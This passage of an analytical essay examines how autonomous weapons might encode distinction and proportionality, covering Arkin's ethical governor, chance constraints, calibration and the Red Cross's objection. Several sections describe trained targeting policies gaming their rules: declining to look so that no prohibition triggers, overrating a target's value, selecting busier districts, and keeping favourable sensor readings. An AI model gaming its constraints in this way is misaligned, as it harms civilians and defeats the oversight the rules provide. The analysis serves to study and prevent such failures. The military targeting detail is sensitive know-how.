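| Constrained Policy Optimization | 100% | 1% | −780 |
| Lagrangian method | 100% | 1% | −691 |

For three of the four methods, perfect behaviour in training was almost no guide to what they would do once an assumption failed. The new shield succeeded 100% of the time, but "success" here means satisfying the repaired rules, and the shield reached that figure partly because the program had relaxed a rule that was impossible to follow.

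This is sensible for a pump, but in a weapon, an automatic process that weakens guarantees could change a rule that a military lawyer had approved, during the mission and without anyone's approval. The repairs are at least readable, so an investigator could see which rule had changed and why. Designers could also let the program weaken only mission goals, not prohibitions. The repair worked this way in the *Seaquest* test. When oxygen began to run out twice as fast as assumed, the program gave up some obligations to reach divers but kept the rule against running out of oxygen.

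A weapon has an advantage over the pump because it can satisfy every prohibition on attacking by holding fire. These prohibitions can conflict with each other only if the weapon has already launched something it cannot recall. The only other possible conflict is between a prohibition and a duty to fire, if the designers give the weapon such a duty.

### The ethical governor

The ethical governor, the best-known published design for checking a weapon's attacks, does include such duties. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented it in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office, and named it after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe speeds. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and blocks any impermissible attack.

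The governor stores its rules as a list of prohibitions and obligations. Each entry contains a logical condition, a readable explanation and the rule's source. Rules from the laws of war are permanent unless two people authorise a change. Rules of engagement, which commanders issue for a particular mission, go into a separate short-term store.

Each time the control software proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then runs its tests in a fixed order:

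1. Is the drone authorised to use lethal force, is there military necessity, and has a human accepted responsibility?
2. Has the drone identified the target with enough certainty? (How much is enough raises problems of its own.)
3. Are all the prohibitions false? A single true one blocks the attack.
4. Is at least one obligation true? If none is, the drone does not fire.
5. Is there a weapon and a release position that would keep the harm acceptable?

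An attack needs a positive reason, and no obligation can override a prohibition. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor alerts friendly forces to take them prisoner.

In the last test, the governor searches for an acceptable weapon and release position, starting with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It discards the positions that violate a prohibition and, from the rest, picks the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the drone does not fire.

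The prototype used made-up figures for each weapon. These are three of them, for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

A second table determines how much harm is acceptable. It grades the military necessity of destroying the target from 1 to 5 and the collateral damage from none to high, and these values are also hypothetical:

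| Military necessity | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| 4 | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| 5 | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |

Unlike a fixed limit on deaths, the harm permitted under the table rises with the importance of the target, as the proportionality rule requires. However, it remains unclear whether anyone can grade military advantage on such a scale.

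The search can fail to minimise harm because it stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable and never compares it with a less effective one. If the harm from the 90% effective bomb fell within the table's limits, the governor would not evaluate a second bomb that was 85% effective and expected to kill a tenth as many civilians. A commander would have to consider the second bomb under the duty in Article 57 to minimise harm.

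### Two simulated strikes

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan demonstrated the governor in a simulator. A drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs patrols an area with two kill zones, where it is permitted to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The underlying software proposes an attack on every enemy target it identifies, so that there are attacks for the governor to stop.

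In the first scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The governor blocks the attack because cemeteries count as cultural landmarks and one prohibition covers identified targets close to a landmark. The decision does not depend on the funeral, so the same prohibition would have blocked a strike on soldiers firing mortars from the cemetery, but not a strike on soldiers holding a funeral in an open field.

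Soldiers at a funeral are still combatants, so distinction alone does not protect them. Any civilian mourners would count as incidental harm. Many people would approve of the governor's result, but for reasons that have little to do with the one that produced it.

The second scenario has a convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition covers the convoy itself, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies. The governor rejects release positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, which a prohibition protects. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy isn't important enough to justify that much harm. It finds a release position for a GBU-12 that spares both buildings. The people in the taxi may die, and no release position would have ruled out civilian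 deaths.

Because of the flaw in its search, the governor did not try a Hellfire after finding an acceptable position for the bomb, although the Hellfire's much smaller radius might have spared the taxi. On the prototype's figures, one Hellfire has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, and all four together would have about 59% if the shots were independent. A commander would have to judge whether to accept 59% instead of the bomb's 90% to save the people in the taxi, but the algorithm settles this by the order in which it tries weapons.

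The encoded rules are also stricter than the law in some respects and looser in others. The hospital rule in the governor's memory prohibits making hospitals the object of attack, but the software enforces it by forbidding any damage to the building. That is stricter than the law, which weighs incidental damage under proportionality. But a hospital 1,000 feet from the bomb would be outside the radius for damage to buildings and well inside the radius for civilian casualties, so the rule would not protect people standing at the entrance. They would count only in the estimate of collateral damage, and only if the drone had detected them.

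The project explicitly assumed accurate identification, and the simulator supplied it. The software whose actions the governor checked proposed the same thing every time and did not learn from being blocked. The demonstration therefore shows that the logic runs and gives the intended answers in two cases, but not how the governor would perform against a policy trained for mission reward. Such a policy would gain from any approach that kept the governor from registering a prohibition that applied.

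The governor also looks less far ahead than a shield. It predicts the blast from each release position but, unlike a shield, does not solve a game to account for how the scene could change. It could therefore permit the launch of a missile with a 20-second flight towards a street that a bus was about to enter.

### Checking the plan before launch

The checks can also start before launch. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) write a mission as a chart of goals. Each goal can end in success, in failure, or with the robot recognising that continuing would break an ethical constraint. The third outcome leads to a different goal, such as consulting a human commander. A logic program checks in advance that the robot can carry out each goal, that it can recognise an approaching violation of each constraint, and that no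 path through the chart ignores a constraint.

Brutzman and colleagues prefer this approach to reward-based methods, which they think risk ranking a mission goal above ethical behaviour. A commander can read the chart and see what the robot may do next, which is hardly possible with a trained policy. But the robot's ability to recognise a violation is entered into the program as a fact, and Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it. The proof will still succeed if the robot's designers have overstated what its sensors can do.

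### The case for the governor and its critics

Arkin argues that a weapon with a governor would be worth having, even if it sometimes erred, as long as it made fewer mistakes than human soldiers, who also kill civilians unlawfully. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he contends that such systems might follow humanitarian law more consistently than people in the confusion of battle, and that calls to ban them are premature. In a later published debate, he described the present level of civilian casualties as "utterly and wholly unacceptable". He would limit the weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and to high-intensity wars between states. In a 2016 lecture, he warned against deploying them hastily.

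It is fair to judge the governor against human soldiers, but its demonstration provides no error rate to compare with theirs. A governor would remove some causes of unlawful killing, such as anger or revenge. It might introduce others, such as a labelling error that leads every drone of the same type to attack the same building.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, objects to the assumption about identification. He argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that a computer can carry out only what someone can specify in enough detail, and that no adequate definition of a civilian exists that programmers could translate into code. Arkin's restriction to narrow missions partly answers this objection. Arkin suggests guarding a perimeter in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, where designers could use a person's location in place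 of a definition. This works only as long as no civilian ever wanders in, and it doesn't help the governor in a town.

Matthias (2011) argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* that the comparison with Watt's governor is dangerously misleading. One reason is that the owner of a steam engine wants it to stay within safe speeds, whereas an army that wants a target destroyed may also want the governor to permit the attack. The design requires two people to change the permanent rules, which gives some protection, but both may work for that army. Whoever plans the mission still sets the short-term rules, the required certainty and the grade of military necessity. Grading a convoy 3 instead of 2 would be enough to permit medium collateral damage, without changing any law in the governor's memory. An outside body could inspect these settings, but the design doesn't require it. Matthias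 also warns that such controllers could come to regulate the battlefield ad hoc, beyond public scrutiny and democratic control.

He also objects that the governor treats ethics as correcting deviations from a reference action. This leaves out conscience and dissent, such as a soldier's refusal to carry out an order that passes every formal test. A defender could answer that the governor only has to enforce the law, and that it can refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened young soldier. That answer gives up the claim, implied by calling the governor "ethical", that it does more than enforce the law. It also doesn't help in the school yard, where a soldier who had heard the children might hold fire even though the camera detected none.

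*Robots and respect* raises a different objection, which would remain even if the governor or shield worked perfectly and fewer civilians died. It accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have admitted, but argues that the principle of distinction rests on more than good consequences, and that leaving targeting to a machine is wrong on those other grounds.

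## Can distinction be a hard rule when identification is uncertain?

Shields and the ethical governor use labels that their designers assume are correct, but a drone over a battlefield has only uncertain evidence about what each vehicle is. Suppose its software estimates the probability $q$ that a vehicle is civilian. If the rule forbids firing whenever $q$ is above zero, the drone never fires, because no sensor can rule out every error. Giving distinction strict priority has the same effect, because waiting carries no risk of attacking a civilian vehicle and therefore ranks above firing at even the most valuable target.

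The alternative is to tolerate some risk, up to a threshold $\delta$:

$$\text{fire only if } \Pr(\text{target is civilian} \mid \text{what the drone has observed}) \le \delta$$

This is a chance constraint on each attack, and the governor's test for "enough certainty" is one version of it. People have to choose $\delta$ and make sure that the drone's estimate of the probability is reliable.

### How much doubt the law allows

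Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I protects people as civilians when their status is in doubt. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

Read literally, the presumption of civilian status would prevent an attack whenever there was the slightest doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject that reading because it contradicts what states have always done. They find that the drafters did not settle how much doubt triggers the presumption. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed ending the presumption once there were reasonable grounds for supposing that the person was about to commit a hostile act, but the other delegates did not accept this.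 A commentary by participants in the negotiations rules out attacks based on "mere speculation" but does not specify how much more certainty an attacker needs.

Schmitt and Schauss collect the standards that states and experts have used since:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| UK military manual | Treat the person as a civilian in cases of "substantial doubt" |
| Red Cross guidance on direct participation (2009) | The certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances |
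| Expert manual on air and missile warfare | Hold back if the doubt would stop a reasonable attacker |
| US rules for ground combat in Afghanistan and Iraq | "Reasonable certainty" |
| US policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields (2013) | "Near certainty" |

The last of these was a policy choice that went beyond the law. The British manual adds that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. The Red Cross guidance also considers urgency and the harm that a mistake would do to either side. None of them gives a value for $\delta$. Schmitt and Schauss doubt that the law contains a fixed threshold. They write the relevant factors as formulae, but warn that using them for mechanical calculation would "badly distort our intent".

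The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, has changed its position on the presumption of civilian status. In its 2015 law-of-war manual, it asserted that customary law contains no such legal presumption, according to a commentary in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series from West Point's Lieber Institute. It said it was concerned that defenders might exploit a presumption by mixing with civilians. Under the 2023 text, quoted in another Lieber Institute commentary, decision-makers "must presume" that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

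The revision still lets commanders decide in good faith how much evidence they need, provided the decision isn't speculative. A critic writing for the Lieber Institute objects that this much discretion "arguably negates the presumption". In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, Voss (2023) sees a significant change in how the department interprets the law but confusion about how to implement it. A court can examine whether a commander acted in good faith, but a drone's designers have to turn "indicates" into a test that software can run.

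### Two skiers and one bullet

Philosophers have the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions in general. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, points out that if people could act only when certain that they were breaking no prohibition, they could do almost nothing. But if any chance that an act broke no prohibition made it permissible, the prohibitions would hardly ever apply. A common response is to permit an act only if the risk of breaking a prohibition is below some threshold.

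In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that thresholds lead to contradictions. In their example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You believe that shooting a murderer is right here and that killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, but you can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

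Suppose your threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

$$1 - 0.94^2 \approx 11.6\%$$

so you may not shoot both. If you answer that each shot counts separately, Jackson and Smith make you a good enough marksman to hit both skiers with one bullet. That is a single act with a risk of 11.6%, so the threshold forbids it while still permitting two bullets to do the same thing. A drone would face this problem if it could destroy two trucks with either two missiles or one bomb.

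Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to the risk each individual bears. Each skier bears a 6% risk, however many bullets there are. But the difficulty returns when one person faces several separate risks. Michael Huemer added that, under this rule, it is better to expose a hundred people to a 9% risk each, which would wrong nine of them on average, than to expose one person to an 11% risk.

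Tarsney counts choices instead. You can spare either skier independently, so you face two choices even if you carry out both with one bullet. He admits it is awkward that the same shot would become impermissible if the only options were to shoot both skiers or neither, because you would then face one choice. An advantage of his view in the drone case is that the designers can list which targets the drone can spare.

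Jackson and Smith also object that any particular threshold, such as 10% rather than 11%, is arbitrary. Tarsney derives one from stochastic dominance, a principle that rules out an option if some alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching at least one. In his example, you might have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you have a ticket to a big game. Keeping a promise outranks everything else, and breaking one is worse than anything else. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

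If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting has a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of 5, while the game has a 50% chance of 20 and a 50% chance of the worst outcome. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given value, so you should paint. If the chance that you promised is 49%, this argument no longer applies, because the game has a 51% chance of reaching 20 and painting has only a 49% chance of doing at least that well.

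The 50% threshold is a minimum, and a drone that met it could still be wrong about nearly half of its targets. Tarsney concedes that 50% looks far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter principles.

### A threshold that military value cannot move

Designers could instead let penalties determine the threshold. If destroying a military truck is worth $v$ points, and destroying a civilian one earns nothing and subtracts $K$, firing beats waiting when

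$$(1-q)\,v > qK, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \frac{v}{v+K}$$

With $K = 1{,}000$, the drone accepts a risk of about 1% for a truck worth 10 points and about 9% for one worth 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar way to represent absolute rules, which caps the value of an act's good consequences below the penalty for killing an innocent person. No benefit then justifies killing someone who is certainly innocent, but a large benefit can justify a small risk of doing so. Without the cap, a truck worth 2,000 points would raise the accepted risk to 67%, and the drone would fire even if the truck was twice as likely to be civilian as military.

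Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, makes essentially this objection to what he calls the Balancing Approach, which he says leading states and scholars have embraced. Under that approach, the certainty soldiers need and the risks they must accept both depend on the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. Haque argues that in many situations this approach would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians.

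His alternative starts with a minimum standard that no military gain can lower. Soldiers may not intentionally kill someone they believe to be a civilian, or someone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above that minimum, the required certainty varies with the harm a mistake could cause, but it also reflects his view that killing a civilian is morally worse than letting someone die. A targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat generally requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant.

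A rough translation for the drone adds a ceiling to the formula:

$$q \le \min\Big(\delta_{\max},\ \frac{v}{v+K}\Big)$$

With $\delta_{\max}$ at 5%, the drone can still attack the truck worth 10 points only if the risk is below about 1%, and the trucks worth 100 and 2,000 only if it is 5% or less. Distinction is then a hard rule in one respect, since no target is valuable enough to justify a risk above the ceiling. The rule doesn't guarantee that the drone will never attack a civilian, and the small risks it permits add up over many attacks.

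*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence as the minimum standard, partly because relying on beliefs creates conceptual and practical problems. The new standard is easier to apply to a machine, since it is hard to ascribe beliefs to one. It is also less demanding if "preponderance" has its usual legal meaning of more likely than not.

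A single probability would not capture part of Haque's standard. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and must also be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Suppose 97% of the vehicles on a road are military. A vehicle the drone has never observed then has a $q$ of 3%, which is under the ceiling. Haque's second condition would plausibly still forbid attacking it, because the drone has no evidence about that particular vehicle.

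### One detector, two districts

Even with an agreed threshold, the drone needs a good estimate of $q$. Suppose a detector scores every vehicle and flags those above some cut-off as military. In tests, it flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. Whether a flagged vehicle is almost certainly military also depends on how many vehicles of each kind there are.

| | Quiet district | Busy district |
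|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 50 | 50 |
| Civilian vehicles | 950 | 10,000 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 9.5 | 100 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 83% | 32% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds. In both districts, a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by $0.95/0.01 = 95$. The odds rise from 50:950 to 5:1 in the quiet district and from 50:10,000 to about 0.48:1 in the busy one. The detector's raw score depends only on the image and not on the traffic, so a cut-off on that score cannot enforce a limit on $q$.

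*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* mentions anti-tank weapons that search for particular sounds or ground vibrations and can mistake heavy construction or farming machinery for armour. It argues that this doesn't make them unlawful, because their mistakes are fairly predictable and commanders can take account of the civilian machinery in the area. That argument is good if a commander chooses the area, but it is weaker if the weapon selects its own search area, because that selection affects what proportion of the vehicles it meets are civilian.

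The reward may train the weapon to choose the worse district. Suppose the weapon can search either district in the same time, has plenty of missiles and earns ten points for each flagged vehicle it destroys. It destroys the same number of military vehicles in each district but earns 570 points in the quiet one and 1,475 in the busy one, so training favours the busy district.

A second sensor can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, requiring both to flag a vehicle leaves about 45 military vehicles and one civilian vehicle in the busy district, so 98% of those flagged are military. But the errors may overlap, because a tractor may look and sound like an armoured vehicle for the same reason. If the second sensor also misidentifies one in five of the civilian vehicles that the first misidentifies, 20 civilian vehicles remain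 and the military share falls to 69%.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of a drone that normally confirms a target by its own image recognition, a human operator and separate intelligence. She suggests that if it loses its communications and has only its camera, it may no longer have sufficient justification and may have to withdraw. A fixed cut-off on the camera's score would not make the drone withdraw when it lost the other two sources.

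### Picking the highest estimate

The obvious improvement is a calibrated probability. A system is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the vehicles it rates as 90% likely to be military are military. Calibration builds the traffic in the test area into the estimate, so it works only if the vehicles the drone attacks resemble those in the test.

Choosing among many possible targets can undermine this. Suppose twenty trucks each have an 80% chance of being military, and the drone may fire only at 90% or above. Its readings are right on average but typically off by six percentage points in either direction, independently for each truck. A single truck's reading reaches 90% about 5% of the time. With twenty trucks, the highest reading averages 91%, and at least one reaches 90% about 62% of the time. When that happens, the drone fires at a truck with a 20% chance of being civilian, twice the permitted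 risk.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest of many tends to be too high, because an estimate is more likely to rank highest when its error is upward. Their remedy is to move each estimate towards the typical value before comparing them, and to move noisier estimates further. In the example, this would return all twenty readings to 80% and the drone would hold fire. An estimate that correctly combines the reading with everything else known about the trucks does not have this bias.

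Calibration makes this correction on average for the test vehicles, but the average can hide large differences. Suppose a system gives a 90% probability of being military to equal numbers of vehicles in open desert and on farmland, when 98% of the desert vehicles and 82% of the farmland vehicles are military. The system is calibrated overall. But if the drone finds more high scores over farmland at harvest time and searches only there, its risk of attacking a civilian vehicle is 18%, not 10%. Designers could calibrate each terrain separately, but a trained policy can respond to far more combinations of light, angle, altitude and traffic than the designers have data for.

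The drone can also keep looking at a vehicle until it gets the answer that earns points. If each look at a civilian vehicle has an independent 1% chance of falsely flagging it as military, twenty looks will flag 18% of civilian vehicles at least once. In the quiet district that is 173 civilian vehicles, alongside nearly all 50 military ones, and the share of flagged vehicles that are military falls from 83% to 22%. The error comes from keeping the favourable look and ignoring the others. If the drone had to count all twenty, a typical military vehicle would get nineteen flags and a typical civilian one would get none, so the drone could easily tell them apart.

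Designers should therefore test calibration on the targets the finished policy selects, not on a general sample of vehicles. They can do this in a simulator, where they know what each vehicle is. Records from a real war are a poor substitute. Just Security describes an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. It found that one in five had killed civilians, over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some victims were near a legitimate target, but many deaths appeared to result from intelligence that confused civilians with combatants. If engineers had calibrated a weapon against the coalition's figures, its confidence estimates would have been much too high.

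### When it pays not to look

Suppose the patrol drone sees a truck that has an 80% chance of being a rocket launcher and a 20% chance of being civilian. Another minute of observation would establish which it is but lower the drone's score by a tenth of a point. The encoded rule forbids firing if the drone has detected that the target is civilian, and the drone gets ten points for destroying any truck it has not identified as civilian.

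If the drone fires at once, it scores 10. If it looks first, it has to let the truck go 20% of the time, and scores $0.8 \times 10 - 0.1 = 7.9$ on average. Looking can only lower its score, so training favours firing at once. The drone passes the test by not looking, so it doesn't need to misread anything or block its own camera.

The incentive reverses if the simulator bases the score on what the truck really was. With ten points for a launcher and a penalty of 20 for a civilian lorry, firing at once scores $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$, while looking first still scores 7.9. Any penalty above half a point makes looking first worth the extra minute. But if the system applies the penalty only when the drone's own sensors have identified a civilian, firing at once scores $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, again slightly more than looking first.

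The law could create a similar incentive if it judged attackers only on what they knew. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that infantry clearing a trench can recognise wounded soldiers whom the pilot of a fast jet cannot, and that the law expects less of the pilot. A method of attack is not illegal merely because it makes an enemy's status hard to determine. This is reasonable for pilots, who don't normally fly fast to avoid seeing the wounded, but a trained policy might choose its altitude to avoid recognising them.

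Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. That duty closes much of this gap, because it makes them responsible for information they could have obtained as well as information they had. It goes further than the presumption in cases of doubt, which helps civilians only if the attacker has doubts.

A strike on a school in Minab, in the first hours of the 2026 US war with Iran, killed almost 170 people, most of them children. According to Recently Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, Iran's military had once occupied the building, and the US government had intelligence that it had since become a school. Defence officials said this information never reached the strike's planners. If the planners believed the building was still military, a rule about doubtful cases would not have stopped them, but a check against the government's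 other intelligence might have. The officials describe a failure to pass on information, so the case isn't evidence of a weapon exploiting a rule. Machines may nevertheless do more of this checking in future. Revised US targeting doctrine from April 2026 envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

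Designers can encode the duty by allowing the drone to fire only after it has gathered enough evidence that the target is military, rather than whenever it has not detected a civilian. The drone then cannot fire without looking, and it must spend the extra minute to earn ten points. Designers can also fix the number and directions of its observations in advance and require it to count every result, so that it cannot collect only favourable evidence.

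"Feasible" is harder to encode. If the rule lets the drone skip a second pass when fuel is low, training may teach it to arrive with fuel for only one. If the rule always requires a second pass, the drone may have to let a launcher fire at a town while it circles back. Haque would require soldiers either to take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty or to hold their fire. Haque would also require further precautions unless they increased the risk to soldiers substantially more than they reduced the risk to civilians. Because nobody is aboard the drone, this standard would usually require the second pass, though the delay might still endanger soldiers within range of the launcher.

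Devitt discusses a condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick that designers could use to check the result. According to Nozick, you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. In a simulator, the designers can replace the launcher with a civilian lorry, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the drone still fires. They can also run the scene with and without the children in the school yard. The wall hides the children from the camera, so it counts no bystanders in either case, and the drone fails the check even though it passes the encoded test. The check covers only the substitutions that the designers think to try.

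## Can proportionality be written as a constraint?

Proportionality also depends on uncertain facts, such as how many people live beside a target. Even when those facts are established, answering the legal question requires someone to compare the expected harm with the anticipated military advantage. A fixed limit on expected deaths leaves out the advantage. A limit of two would allow the patrol drone to kill two people to destroy an unattended supply trailer, but not three to stop a launcher about to fire at a crowded town.

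### A limit that moves with the advantage

The limit on expected harm $h$ therefore has to rise with the anticipated advantage $a$:

$$h \le f(a)$$

The function $f$ gives the most harm that would not be excessive for a given advantage $a$. Computing with this limit is hardly more difficult than with a fixed one. In every state, the designers remove the attacks whose harm $h$ exceeds $f(a)$ and maximise reward over the remaining actions. They can also write the rule as a CMDP that limits the excess harm of attacks, $\max(0,\ h - f(a))$, to zero. Without the cut-off at zero, an attack well below its limit would help offset an excessive attack elsewhere.

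The simplest choice is a straight line, $f(a) = pa$, where $p$ is the number of deaths allowed per point of advantage. A fixed penalty is equivalent to such a line, with $p = 1/\lambda$. But a straight line may not match people's judgements. Option C, the launcher beside the flats, is worth 10 points with two expected deaths, and is excessive by assumption. A commander might still reasonably accept an attack worth 5 points with one expected death. Both attacks gain five points per expected death, so any straight line permits both or forbids both.

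A curve can separate them. With $f(a) = \sqrt{a/5}$, which is invented purely for illustration, the allowances are:

| Advantage | Expected deaths allowed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 45 | 3.0 |

This curve permits the smaller attack and forbids C. It would permit C only if the launcher were worth at least 20 points.

The advantage in $f(a)$ is better kept separate from the mission reward. If the engineers doubled all mission rewards, C's value would rise to 20, and a formula that used the reward as the advantage would permit the attack beside the flats. A separate score on a fixed scale avoids this and gives a military lawyer something stable to approve.

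Measuring harm takes more than counting deaths. Chatham House counts disease as injury to civilians, sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, and counts damage to the natural environment as damage to civilian objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross also counts indirect effects, however distant in time or place, if they are reasonably foreseeable. If a strike cuts the power to a hospital, a drone that counts only the people within the blast radius may record no harm.

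### Overrating the target

A policy can make a forbidden attack pass a fixed limit on harm only by understating the harm. If the limit rises with the target's value, the policy can also do this by overstating that value.

The drone's software might rate launchers from camera images, giving 10 points to short-range launchers and 20 to long-range ones. The launcher beside the flats is short-range, so the allowance is 1.4 deaths and the drone may not fire. But from a low angle at dusk, the launcher's tubes look longer and the software gives it 20 points. The allowance rises to two deaths and the drone fires, even though its estimate of the harm was accurate.

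Training can favour the low approach even if the simulator bases the reward only on the launcher's true value, because the attack is worth 10 points once it is permitted, compared with 6 for the launcher in the field. If the simulator bases the reward on the rating, the drone receives 20 points.

Random errors have a similar effect because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose the drone finds twenty short-range launchers, each with two expected deaths nearby, and its ratings are typically off by five points. There is about a 37% chance that it will rate at least one of them at 20 or more and attack it.

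Errors in estimating military advantage are also harder to discover than errors in estimating harm. After an attack, investigators can try to count the dead, but they cannot observe how the battle would have gone if the launcher had survived. A simulator helps less with advantage than with identification, because it has a correct answer for whether a vehicle is civilian, but the advantage of destroying that vehicle is whatever number the designers assigned.

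Designers can reduce the problem by using a cautious estimate of the advantage in $f$. If they subtract two typical errors, a rating of 20 counts as only 10, and the attack beside the flats stays forbidden. This would also block attacks on real long-range launchers until the drone had measured them more precisely, which creates an incentive to take a better look. Alternatively, a commander could set a value for each type of target before the mission. The drone could then not raise these values, though it could still mistake one type for another. The values would also be out of date if the battle changed.

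### The Red Cross's objection

All of this assumes that a suitable $f$ exists and that a machine may apply it. The International Committee of the Red Cross disputes at least the second assumption. In a position paper first published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, it argues that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions "presuppose context-specific human judgement". In its view, people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and cannot delegate this to machines.

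The paper also gives practical reasons. The people who activate an autonomous weapon do not choose the specific target, time or place of the strike. The expected harm depends on who is nearby, and the advantage of destroying one of two identical objects can change as the wider battle develops. Users must therefore make sure before activation that every strike the weapon might carry out would be proportionate, across the area and for as long as it is active.

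For the patrol drone, $h \le f(a)$ must hold in the worst foreseeable case, including a strike near the school yard at break time. If it does not, the commander has to reduce the patrol's area or hours until it does. In an empty desert, the expected harm is zero, so the choice of $f$ does not matter. The Red Cross therefore wants a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

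The legal and practical arguments need separate answers. A drone that updates its estimates just before firing may have better information about the people near the target than the commander had an hour earlier, so the practical difficulty is partly an engineering problem. Better sensors would not answer the legal argument that a human must make the judgement. But that argument is the Red Cross's reading of the law, and the paper acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules. It also accepts that machines can carry out some technical tasks. Its remark that certain assessments cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae is about deciding whether a person may be attacked, not about proportionality.

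Chatham House's account of proportionality is easier to express as a formula. It describes assigning "a value or weight" to the harm and to the advantage, then balancing the two. It calls "excessive" a "wide but not indeterminate standard", which suggests that some attacks are clearly excessive and others clearly are not, with a broad range of unclear cases between them.

### A weapon assembled from legal tests

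Two Dutch-based computer scientists and a lawyer have tried to show that a machine could apply the rules. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outlined a hypothetical targeting system, and Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, developed it in more detail. They took the procedure that NATO commanders use to select and attack targets, extracted the legal tests from it, and gave each test its own software module:

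1. The commander sets goals as minimum scores, for instance for ground gained or for disruption of the enemy.
2. The system lists the available options. Each combines a target, a weapon, ammunition and a method of delivery.
3. A distinction module removes the options aimed at people or objects that may not be attacked.
4. A prediction module lists the possible results of each remaining option, with their probabilities.
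5. An evaluation module scores each result for military advantage and for the welfare of civilians. Programmers can write the scoring formula themselves, or train it on results that human annotators have scored.
6. The system averages the scores, weighting each result by its probability.
7. It checks each option for proportionality, minimisation of harm, treaty bans on particular weapons, and the commander's goals. Another test covers Article 57(3), which requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military advantage to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.
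8. It ranks the options that pass every test by military advantage. If none passes, it does not attack.

The system repeats the process as circumstances change. A commander can also delegate only some of the modules, for example by deciding proportionality personally and leaving the drone to minimise harm.

The main strength of this design is its explicit legal tests. Even if the prediction and scoring modules use neural networks that nobody can fully explain, an investigator can see which tests an option passed or failed, and with what scores.

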